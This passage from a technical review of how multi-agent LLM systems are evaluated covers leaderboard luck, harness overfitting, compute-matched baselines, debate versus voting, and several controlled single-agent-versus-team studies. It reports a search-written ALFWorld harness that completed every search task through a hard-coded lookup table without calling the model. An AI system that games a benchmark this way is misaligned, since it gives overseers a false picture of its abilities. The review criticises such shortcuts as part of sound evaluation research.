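The same bias affects leaderboards, where the highest score is partly due to luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew random sets of tasks and re-ranked the systems. They estimated that the bias inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

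Rerunning the chosen version removes some of the luck from its score. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), three harness versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the researchers selected them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. A rerun on the same tasks doesn't remove overfitting, because a rule the developers wrote that helps only with those tasks will help in the rerun too.

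The remedy is to tune the harness on a separate development set, choose the final version on a validation set, and use the test set once at the end. In *AgentSWE* (2026), AI coding agents revised other agents and chose the best versions using 10 to 50 development cases. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on those cases but only 1.8 on held-out ones. A validation score isn't a safe substitute for a test score either. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the test score was lower than the best validation score in 115 of 162 harness searches.

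Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for validation and 34 for the final test. After an automated search for better harnesses, the original and revised harnesses both averaged 63.2% on the test tasks. This is a reason for caution about automated tuning, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a real gain of several points.

A held-out set from the same benchmark can also allow the same shortcuts. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined harnesses that a search program had written for ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. One harness contained a table of where objects are usually found and completed every task used in the search without calling the model. New ALFWorld tasks might not expose that shortcut, but a different kind of household simulation probably would.

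Ding and colleagues found significant gains in 21 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. They attributed an average of 54% of the gain to overfitting and 14% to extra computation. Many of their models were small, and AI agents wrote the harnesses, so these shares may not apply to systems that engineers tune by hand.

### When repeated runs cost too much

Repeated runs are expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, reliably detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each system, and a 1-point difference takes 36. They acknowledge that academic groups would find it hard to afford this many runs.

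Smaller benchmarks need more runs to detect the same difference. At Symbolica's reported price, one run of Agentica with Opus 4.6 costs about $830. If results on ARC-AGI-2 tasks vary between runs as much as those on SWE-bench tasks, a 120-task test would need about 37 runs of each system to detect a 2-point difference, and the Agentica runs alone would cost roughly $31,000. Detecting a 6.25-point difference would take only about four runs of each system, which is a reasonable expense for a headline claim. Even then, the result would apply to those 120 tasks and not necessarily to similar ones.

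One run on many tasks can provide good evidence. Its standard error already includes both the choice of tasks and the randomness of the answers, because both affect how much the results vary from task to task. For example, Kimi Team's swarm beat the context-clearing single agent by 3.5 points on BrowseComp in one run of each. If both answered all 1,266 questions, the unpaired interval is about ±3.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to the different prompts and budgets.

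When more tasks are available, running them is usually a better use of money than repeating the same ones. In an example by Miller where the chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, running 400 tasks once gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while running 100 tasks four times gives 3.5. Miller suggests about 1,000 tasks as a reasonable size for a new benchmark that has to detect a 3-point difference.

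Repeats are more useful when the benchmark is small and fixed. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more to a paired difference than the choice of tasks, so even a few repeats can make the comparison much more precise. Developers can also save money by testing fewer tasks. *DeltaSelect* (2026) proposes a fixed subset of tasks for comparing a baseline with a new version, but its error estimate covers only the differences between runs.

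A single run can't measure how consistently an agent solves the same task, so it gives no direct estimate of pass^k. It can also fail to reveal a disturbance that affects many tasks at once, such as a slow model server on the day of the test. A developer who can afford only one full run could rerun both systems on a random sample of tasks on another day to check for these problems.

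## What theory says about more agents and more computation

A gain that is clearly larger than chance may still not come from teamwork. Suppose five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The team makes ten model calls, but developers often compare it with a single call. The team might do better because it drew several answers and kept the most common one, because it spent more tokens on reasoning, or because the agents learned something from one another. Only the last is a benefit of communication, since a single agent can also draw more answers or reason for longer.

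### Samples, thinking and communication

*PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation; Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, November 2026) separates these explanations by which model calls read which outputs. A *thread* is a series of calls in which each call reads only the task and earlier outputs from the same series. "More samples" means several one-call threads with a fixed rule for combining their answers, as in self-consistency. "More thinking" means one long thread. "More agents" means that at least one call reads another thread's output.

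By this definition, ten subagents that never message each other still form a communicating system if an orchestrator reads their reports. The smallest such system produces several independent drafts, then uses one model call to read them all and write the final version. For research reports and other free text, where a program can't count votes, this is the right simple baseline for a team that exchanges several rounds of messages.

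Voting by itself can raise accuracy. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time. But voting amplifies whichever answer the model favours, so if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. With many possible answers, the correct one only has to be the most common, so voting can help even when the model is usually wrong.

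Answers from the same model also tend to be wrong together, which limits the benefit. If *K* answers have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average varies as much as the average of this many independent answers:

effective number of answers = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

By this measure, five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The measure is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes.

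A lone agent can spend a large budget on sampling more answers and voting on them, or on thinking longer, and it isn't obvious which is better. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares the error that remains under each method as the budget grows. Voting can't fix questions that the model gets wrong more than half the time, so with a large enough budget it wins only if these are rarer than the errors that persist however long the model thinks. In the paper's example, a single sample fails 5.5% of the time and the samples have a correlation of 0.12, which implies that voting leaves an error of at most 3.1%. Voting then beats longer thinking if the latter's error levels off above 3.1%. Developers who want a strong baseline should therefore try both.

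### Six resources and a directional rule

"The same budget" can mean several things, so PACE records six resources for each system.

| Resource | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking tokens | Text the model generates while reasoning, over all calls |
| Total tokens | All input and output, including messages that agents read again |
| Money | The charge for the model calls |
| Time | Elapsed time, or the summed time of all calls |
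| Samples | Independent attempts at the task |
| Tool calls | Searches, program runs, tests and other outside checks |

Two systems can take the same amount of time, as measured by Moonshot's "critical steps", and still use very different numbers of tokens. Samples also need to be counted separately from model calls. If five agents each answer three times, they make 15 calls but only five independent attempts, because every answer after an agent's first depends on what the agents have read.

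Evaluators should choose which resources to match before they see the results, and give both systems the same models and tools. They should also report whether they controlled each resource, matched it approximately, only measured it or didn't record it. They should leave unrecorded resources blank, since entering zero would understate the system's resource use.

Exact matching on all six is usually impossible, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a directional rule:

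- A gain counts only against a baseline that used at least as much of every chosen resource.
- A baseline that used no more of any chosen resource rules a gain out if it scored as well or better.
- Any other result leaves the question open.

The rule works because a team's extra resources can explain why it beat a baseline, but not why it lost to one. A baseline that lost might have won with the team's budget. Even a gain that counts under the rule is only a gain over one baseline, because another design without communication might have done better with the same budget.

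Many of the gains that developers report are still unresolved under this rule. For example, Agentica cost more than its baselines, and Kimi Team gave no token count for its swarm.

### A debate that lost to a vote

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a vote decides the final answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested debate among five agents, using two small open models on seven benchmarks, and compared it with a vote on the agents' opening answers. Averaged over the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run scored 0.670, the vote on opening answers 0.747 and the debate 0.715.

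Against the single run, the debate appears to have gained 0.045. The vote divides this into two parts:

debate − single run = (vote − single run) + (debate − vote)

0.045 = 0.076 − 0.031

Based on the unrounded averages, sampling raised the score by 0.076, and discussion then lowered it by about 0.03. The vote can't have used more of any resource than the debate, which also had to produce the opening answers, so the vote's higher score rules out an average gain from discussion. The true effect of coordination may be worse than −0.031, because a vote with the debate's full budget could include more than five samples.

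Both models scored about 3.1 points lower on average with debate than with voting, but the difference varied a great deal between benchmarks. On arithmetic, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% with voting and 76% with debate. Without arithmetic, Qwen's average is 0.2 points higher with debate, while the average for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B is still 2.5 points lower. The average loss for the two models then shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.2.

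The debate did no better than the vote in eight of the 14 combinations, which rules out a gain there. It did better in the other six, but the vote had used fewer tokens, so those cases don't show whether the debate itself helped. The results are good evidence that the debate's apparent advantage over a single run came from sampling, but weaker evidence that discussion generally does harm.

### How many samples a debate costs

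To count as a gain over voting at equal tokens, a debate has to beat a vote with enough samples to use as many tokens as the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for that number. Let *K* be the number of agents and *T* the number of rounds, including the opening answers. Let *r* be the output's share of the tokens in one sample. If each agent reads only the other agents' latest answers, then:

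samples at equal tokens = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first term covers the KT calls, and the second covers the messages the agents read. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the total is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 samples, four times as many as the five-sample vote uses.

Counting tokens directly gives the same figure. If the prompt and each answer are 300 tokens each, one sample uses 600 tokens, and the opening round uses 5 × 600 = 3,000. In the second round, each agent reads the prompt and four answers and writes a new answer, which takes 1,800 tokens, or 9,000 for all five agents. The total is 12,000 tokens, enough for 20 samples.

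Systems that use the same number of tokens can still differ in price. The debate in this example generates 3,000 output tokens and the 20 samples generate 6,000, so the vote costs more if output tokens are priced higher than input tokens.

Token use rises quickly as debates get longer. Three rounds with the same ratio use as many tokens as 35 samples, or 52.5 if every agent rereads all the answers from all earlier rounds, including its own. Choi and colleagues don't count the opening answers as a round, so their two-round debate has *T* = 3 in this formula. If their ratio was also 0.5, the debate would have used at least as many tokens as 35 samples, and it still lost on average to a vote over five.

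### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general reason to expect little benefit from communication between agents. Their four-step argument uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

1. Let *Y* be the correct answer and *C* the full context available to a single agent, including its own earlier reasoning.
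2. In a team, the agent that gives the final answer reads messages *M* that other agents wrote from *C*. They may have written them partly at random, but nothing else about *Y* went into them.
3. The data processing inequality then gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I(Y; C) is the average amount by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any.
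4. The best possible error rate from *C* is therefore no higher than from *M*. Someone who has *C* could always write the same messages and then follow the team's own rule for choosing an answer. They might also do better by using something that the messages left out.

For example, suppose the answer is one of four equally likely ferry lines, and the context determines which one. The context carries two bits of information about the answer. If a subagent reports only that the answer is one of two particular lines, its message carries one bit, and even a perfect reader of that message will be wrong half the time.

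By this argument, splitting a fixed thinking budget among agents should not help a model that uses its context perfectly. In Tran and Kiela's own experiments, single agents matched or beat teams at every budget except the smallest.

A related result concerns work instead of information. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, study a simplified mathematical model of the networks behind LLMs. They prove that one agent can reproduce any team's computation with the same total amount of work, up to a constant factor, by taking each teammate's part in turn. A team can still save time or handle a larger input, depending on the task:

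- To look up one entry in a long list, each agent searches its own part and the one that finds the entry reports it. The team can handle a longer list with almost no communication.
- To find out whether a series of 1,000 coin flips has an even number of heads, ten agents can check 100 flips each and combine their results. This takes roughly a tenth of the time but about the same total work.
- To find the friend of someone's boss, an agent has to identify the boss first. Dividing the facts among agents adds messages without shortening the chain of steps.

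These results give some theoretical support to speed claims such as Moonshot's, but less to the idea that a team of agents can reason to answers that one agent with the same total computation could not reach.

### Where the data processing argument stops

The data processing inequality concerns an ideal reader, who extracts everything that a text implies. Real models extract much less. The 9,000 rows of the ferry log determine the North Line's cancellation rate, so the statement that 47 of 1,000 sailings were cancelled adds nothing to the log, but a model can use that statement much more reliably than the rows. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a reader with limited computing power can extract. Under this definition, processing can create information, contrary to the inequality. A subagent's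 summary or a program's output can therefore help even when it comes entirely from text that the lead agent already has.

Long contexts are the clearest practical case. Tran and Kiela point out that their proof compares the messages with the full context *C*, not with the degraded version a model effectively uses when *C* is long or noisy. A subagent that reads one short part carefully may pass on something a single agent would miss.

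Anchan and Sen turn this into a model of when dividing a task pays off. A single agent's chance of error rises with every step because its context keeps growing. A series of fresh agents avoids that, but each handoff loses some information. If the loss from context grows in a straight line and a new agent takes over after every step, the divided system wins on tasks with more steps than:

2(h + λs) / (λk)

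Here *h* is the loss from one handoff, λ is the loss that each extra token of context adds to a step, *s* is the length of the handoff summary in tokens, and *k* is the number of tokens each step adds. (The model measures losses as negative logarithms of success rates, so that they add up over steps. For small values, a loss of 0.02 is about a 2% chance of failure.)

Anchan and Sen give the example of an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds 400 tokens (k), a summary takes 300, the penalty for a handoff (h) is 0.02, and λ is 0.000005. The formula gives 21.5, so a single agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain that hands over to a fresh agent after every transaction does better from 22 onwards. On long ledgers, it is better still to hand over less often, and the best number of transactions per agent is √(2h / λk), or about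 4.5 here. If the model's accuracy didn't fall as its context grew, λ would be zero and the single agent would never do worse than the chain, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

They also tested the model on a real ledger task. They used single-agent runs and runs with a handoff to measure how accuracy fell as context grew and how much each handoff reduced it. Based on these measurements, the model predicted that the crossover would come at 10 steps and that agents working five steps each would outperform a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps. The agents did outperform it at all three lengths, and their success rates were within 9 percentage points of the predictions. This is encouraging for such a simple model, but the test covered one LLM and one task, and no run was shorter than 20 steps, so the crossover remains untested.

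A single agent can make the same trade-off and get this benefit by summarising its work and clearing its context. This may be why Moonshot's single agent closed most of its gap with the swarm once it could discard old text.

The data processing argument also fails if new information arrives from outside. When a subagent searches the web and finds a document that was not in *C*, its message can contain more information about the answer than *C* did. Anchan and Sen note that a similar theorem by Ao and colleagues, about an ideal central decision maker, also holds only when no new outside signals arrive. But a lone agent with the same search tool could find the same document and add it to its context, and the argument would then apply to the larger *C*. Search therefore explains why an agent with tools can beat one without them, but it doesn't by itself favour a team.

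Running code can give an agent new information or only help it process what it has. A program that counts rows in a file the agent already has tells an ideal reader nothing new, though it helps a real model a great deal. A program that queries a live database, or tests a patch on software whose behaviour the agent can't work out from its context, provides new information.

In a related result, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if the agents' private evidence adds nothing to what they all share, no exchange of messages can add information about the answer. The proof assumes an ideal reader and no outside feedback, so it doesn't cover agents that run tests or searches between messages. It also doesn't imply that voting is better than debate at equal tokens, because real models improve with extra computation and discussion is one way to use it. Only experiments can determine whether voting or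 debate is the better use of the tokens.

Teams can gain more when their members hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different coin and have to say whether the total number of heads is even. One or two coins reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it, so a vote among agents that can't communicate would do no better than chance. Agents that can communicate still have to share what they saw and interpret it correctly, and a single agent that could see all three coins would not need the discussion.

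### When discussion lowers accuracy

Discussion can make a good group worse even if agents are more likely to correct a mistake than to make one. In a simple model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, each round turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability *a* and a right answer into a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the answers is right before the round, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)a − pb

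Accuracy falls whenever *p* is above the threshold a / (a + b).

Suppose wrong agents correct themselves 20% of the time and right agents switch to a wrong answer 10% of the time. Discussion then raises accuracy only if it starts below a threshold of 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%. If 80 of 100 answers start out right, discussion fixes 4 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy drops to 76%. If only 50 start out right, it fixes 10 and spoils 5, so accuracy rises to 55%. More rounds would bring both figures closer to 67%. The same discussion can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose.

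The model treats the two probabilities as constant, although an agent is probably more likely to switch when most of the others disagree with it. In Choi and colleagues' model, each agent instead keeps a tally of support for each answer and adds the answers it reads. An agent with a tally of six for the right answer and four for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. If it reads five answers from agents with the same tally, it can expect three right and two wrong, which makes the tally nine to six, still 60%. A single debate may raise or lower an agent's belief in the right answer, but on average the belief doesn't change. In their experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

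A majority vote can become less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they copy one another until they all agree, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. Such copying may explain why the debate in Choi and colleagues' study scored between the single run and the vote, although nobody has fitted the copying model to their data.

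Developers can estimate *a* and *b* from run logs, but they can't use the resulting threshold as independent evidence that a discussion helped, because it exceeds the starting accuracy if and only if accuracy rose. Agents also change some answers when they try again, so a proper test needs a control group that answers again without reading any messages.

An outside check can raise the threshold. If a test suite in the example let through every correct change and blocked 90% of the harmful ones, *b* would fall from 10% to 1% and the threshold would rise from 67% to about 95%. The group that started at 80% would then improve to 83.2% instead of dropping to 76%. A single agent that revises its own answers could use the same test suite, so a fair baseline has to include the test suite too.

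## Controlled comparisons of single agents and teams

Several research groups have compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using the same models. They tried to give both sides equal resources, but each group matched a different resource. On average the teams did no better than single agents, and often did worse. Individual results included some large gains and some larger losses.

### Equal thinking budgets on chained questions

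Tran and Kiela tested their data processing argument on multi-hop questions, which need several facts in a chain, such as the birthplace of the person who directed a given film. They used two question sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and took only four-step questions from MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all without search or other tools. Each system had the same cap on thinking tokens, and a team had to share its cap among its members. There were five team designs:

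- Sequential: a planner splits the question into steps, one worker after another solves them, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- Subtask-parallel: workers solve separate subtasks at the same time.
- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all read the whole question.
- Debate: two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- Ensemble: several workers answer independently and a judge model picks one answer.

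The table gives average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Best of the five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% (debate) |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% (debate) |
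| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% (parallel roles) |

The last column favors the teams because it shows the best team design, chosen after the results were known. The single agent still leads at 500 tokens and above.

With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, every team except the ensemble beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because 100 tokens are too few for either side to reason usefully. The Gemini teams also got to use more tokens than the single agent, because Google's API doesn't strictly enforce the thinking budget. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% as a single agent using 84 thinking tokens and 65.4% as a sequential team using 281, by the API's count. With the two open models, where the budget was enforced, debate beat the single agent by an average of only about 2 points.

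The API's token counts are doubtful. With a cap of 10,000, the API reported 1,687 thinking tokens for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on MuSiQue, but the visible reasoning came to about 359. Tran and Kiela therefore compared systems by the budget they requested, the only quantity they could set. They also found that a single Gemini agent tended to stop reasoning early, so they added a version whose prompt asks the agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, this version raised Flash's score on MuSiQue from 33.1% to 35.4%, but it did not consistently help the open models.

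At the higher caps, the single agents usually left most of their budget unused. With a cap of 10,000 on MuSiQue, the single DeepSeek agent used 724 tokens and scored 41.7%, while the debate used 2,506 and scored 36.0%. Under the directional rule for comparing budgets, this result rules out a gain for the debate on thinking tokens, because the single agent used fewer and scored higher.

The strongest result for a team has the opposite problem. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a cap of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0%, the plain single agent 41.9%, and the single agent with the longer prompt 45.5%. But the API counted about 4,600 tokens for debate, 1,500 for the plain agent and 2,300 for the agent with the longer prompt, so extra thinking could explain debate's lead. Small differences in this study also deserve little weight, because Tran and Kiela treat two systems as tied if their confidence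 intervals overlap, and a few of the published intervals don't contain the corresponding score.

The comparison with the sequential team is firmer because it includes a breakdown by question. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000, both systems were right on 265 and both were wrong on 714. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the team on 72, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

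The team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's, which helped when the single agent had settled on an answer too soon. More often, the team drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases the team lost, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final reply.

Tran and Kiela also tested the exception their theory allows, in which a single agent can't use its context well. They damaged the input to Qwen3-30B in four ways and compared the single agent with the sequential team at 1,000 tokens. When they masked 70% of the tokens, the team scored 23.1% and the single agent scored 22.0%. The team also led when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random words. The single agent stayed slightly ahead when they deleted 70% of the tokens, and it led throughout when they added irrelevant sentences.

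These results fit the prediction, but the damage had only a mild effect. The single agent scored 26.0% on undamaged questions and 22.9% with 70% of the tokens deleted. Random damage also poorly imitates what happens to an agent after hours of searching, when its context is full of relevant and half-relevant text.

Teams haven't overtaken single agents with newer models. With unlimited thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team. But all of these questions require a chain of dependent steps, so dividing the work among agents has little benefit.

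### Six benchmarks with tools

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on tasks that require tools. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five system designs on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Every design used the same prompts and tools.

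The four team designs differ in how their agents communicate. Agents in an "independent" team never communicate, and the system joins their outputs together. A "centralized" team has an orchestrator, agents in a "decentralized" team debate, and a "hybrid" team has both an orchestrator and debate. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives average scores for each benchmark.

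| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
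| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The finance tasks divide naturally because one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and all three report to the orchestrator. A PlanCraft task may need only three moves, such as looking up a recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team split this into separate jobs for looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although the first two took almost no effort. The agents then used their budget on messages to one another.

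Across all six benchmarks, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%. With a spread that wide, the average is little help in choosing a system, so Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to predict which configurations would do well.

### The 45% threshold

The best-known result of the regression is that adding agents tends to help only when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks. The threshold comes from two coefficients. If *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, then:

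effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

This reaches zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. A threshold is reasonable in principle, because a strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix while the coordination overhead stays the same. But the 45% figure is uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient (0.040) runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which puts the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.7 above.

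Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 15 of 16 validation configurations (94%). Each configuration paired a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench and included only 20 tasks. The regression in the paper's current version also includes these two benchmarks, so this isn't a clean test on new data.

Small samples can also make a threshold appear where none exists. Suppose a single agent and a team both truly solve 45% of tasks. On 20 tasks, each score will typically be off by about 11 points. If the single agent happens to score 55%, the team will probably score lower, and if it scores 35%, the team will probably score higher. If the errors are independent, a rule that teams help below 45% and hurt above it would match the scores three quarters of the time.

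Always choosing the single agent would also have worked fairly well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted 18 comparisons between single agents and centralized teams on these two benchmarks from the preprint, and the team was ahead in only five. Getting 15 of 16 right is still better than always choosing the single agent, but by a much smaller margin than over coin flips.

The statistics support a weaker claim than Kim and colleagues' statement that the single agent's score is the most robust predictor of whether coordination helps. When they accounted for the relatedness of configurations on the same benchmark, the single agent's score still predicted the overall score, which is unsurprising because a task that is hard for one agent is usually hard for a team. The saturation claim depends on the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which they list among the "directional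 patterns" rather than the confirmed effects. They now describe the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

The regression's cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variance in the scores of configurations left out of the fit. Three simple predictors (model strength, the number of tools and the number of agents) alone give 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. An earlier version of the preprint reported 0.524 from 180 configurations on four benchmarks. One of its effects, a growing penalty for communication on tasks with many tools, was highly significant on those four but not after the researchers added the other two. This is a reason not to apply the formula to a seventh benchmark.

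The regression is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a model based only on the LLM's capability. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the result is most useful for tasks that closely resemble one of them.

It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, and the maximum number of iterations. Yet single agents took 7.2 turns on average and centralized teams took 27.7, and the reported success per thousand tokens implies that the centralized teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses on PlanCraft are even more convincing, because they lost with more resources. The 28-point gain on Finance Agent is less certain, though extra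 tokens alone probably don't explain a gain that large. The study has no voting baseline to settle this, because its independent teams joined their answers without choosing between them.

### One winner among six designs

The choice of team design also matters. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. Every system used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with the same tools and scoring. Each system ran all 3,302 tasks three times.

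One design, EvoAgent, averaged 79.70% over all tasks, compared with 76.65% for the single agent, and it scored higher in all three runs. With this many tasks, a 3-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The other five designs trailed the single agent by 1.71 to 8.76 points.

Some of the losing designs beat the single agent by a wide margin on one benchmark. ChatEval scored 22.25 points higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but trailed the single agent overall while using 4.34 times as many tokens. LLM-Debate gained 9.67 points on the coding test HumanEval but lost 1.96 points overall, with 1.39 times the tokens. Six designs on ten benchmarks give 60 comparisons, and a developer who published only the best of them could make almost any design look good.

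The experiment's design limits what the EvoAgent result can show. Fu and colleagues gave the single agent the same step limits and measured token use, but didn't equalise it. They also tested only one single-agent design. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before it answers, so any system that makes it write more, including a single agent that checks its own work, might score higher. Current models already do much of this extra reasoning and checking by default.

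### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the PACE rules for comparing budgets to the published tables of nine studies, which covered 516 team configurations. In 474 comparisons against baselines that sampled several answers or matched some resource, the teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the baseline 74% of the time. Even against a single answer from one model, they averaged 3.2 points lower.

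The audit also measured how often a gain disappears against a stronger baseline. In 123 cases, a team beat a single answer and the same study also reported a baseline with several samples. The gain disappeared against that baseline in 53 of these cases, but only 15 of the 53 original gains over a single answer were clearly larger than chance.

The 4.2-point deficit is not an estimate for multi-agent systems in general. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of claims about teams, and one of them supplies 140 of the 474 comparisons. Without that study, the average deficit is 2.9 points. The audit includes the studies by Tran and Kiela, Kim and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their results. When a study actually matched a resource, the average deficit was 1.2 points. For Tran and Kiela, the average deficit is 0.7 points, and it becomes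 a gain of 0.2 points if their sequential team is counted as a single agent that thinks in several steps.

Only the study by Wunderlich and colleagues had a positive average, a gain of 2.0 points, but the audit could use only two of its configurations. Ke and colleagues reported a gain of 8.9 points for their own method over their own baselines, but a later audit found the same method 2.4 points behind. This is only one method, but such a reversal would be expected if people who build a team put less work into the baselines they compare it with.

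### Debate with irrelevant messages

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried to separate the effect of a discussion's content from the effect of the extra computation. Five copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, debated 250 questions from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro for three rounds. They scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used about 14,000. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so the experiment rules out only a large benefit from discussion.

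He then replaced each message with one about a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's length. This "placebo" debate scored 55.0%, so the real messages added at most a couple of points. Real debate also made the agents overconfident. It ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

In a second task, the five agents had to share what they knew, because each saw all the clues that favoured a wrong candidate but only two of the six that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The debating team used about 23,600 tokens and was right 18.2% of the time, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates. Voting without discussion was right 1.0% of the time with a similar token budget. All five agents mentioned all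 of their private clues in only 6% of cases.

Results from a model this small are weak evidence about current systems. Groups of stronger models did much better in Anthropic's tests that split information among agents. The best groups chose the right option about 85% of the time, according to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of that research. A single agent with all the information did better.

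### Web applications with current models

Most of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. The most current test is *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) by Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks. The company had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Browser agents then tested each application by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests passed.

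Vals AI tested each model alone and as the leader of a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. A lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. Both leads received the same short instruction to split the work, delegate it and then check the result. Teams and single agents had the same task prompt, computing environment and grader. Vals AI measured cost and time but didn't match budgets.

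| Model and effort | Score: single → team | Difference (95% interval) | Cost per app: single → team | Median minutes: single → team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | +7.3 (2.3 to 12.4) | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to 4.5) | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to 2.5) | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
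| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to 8.3) | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

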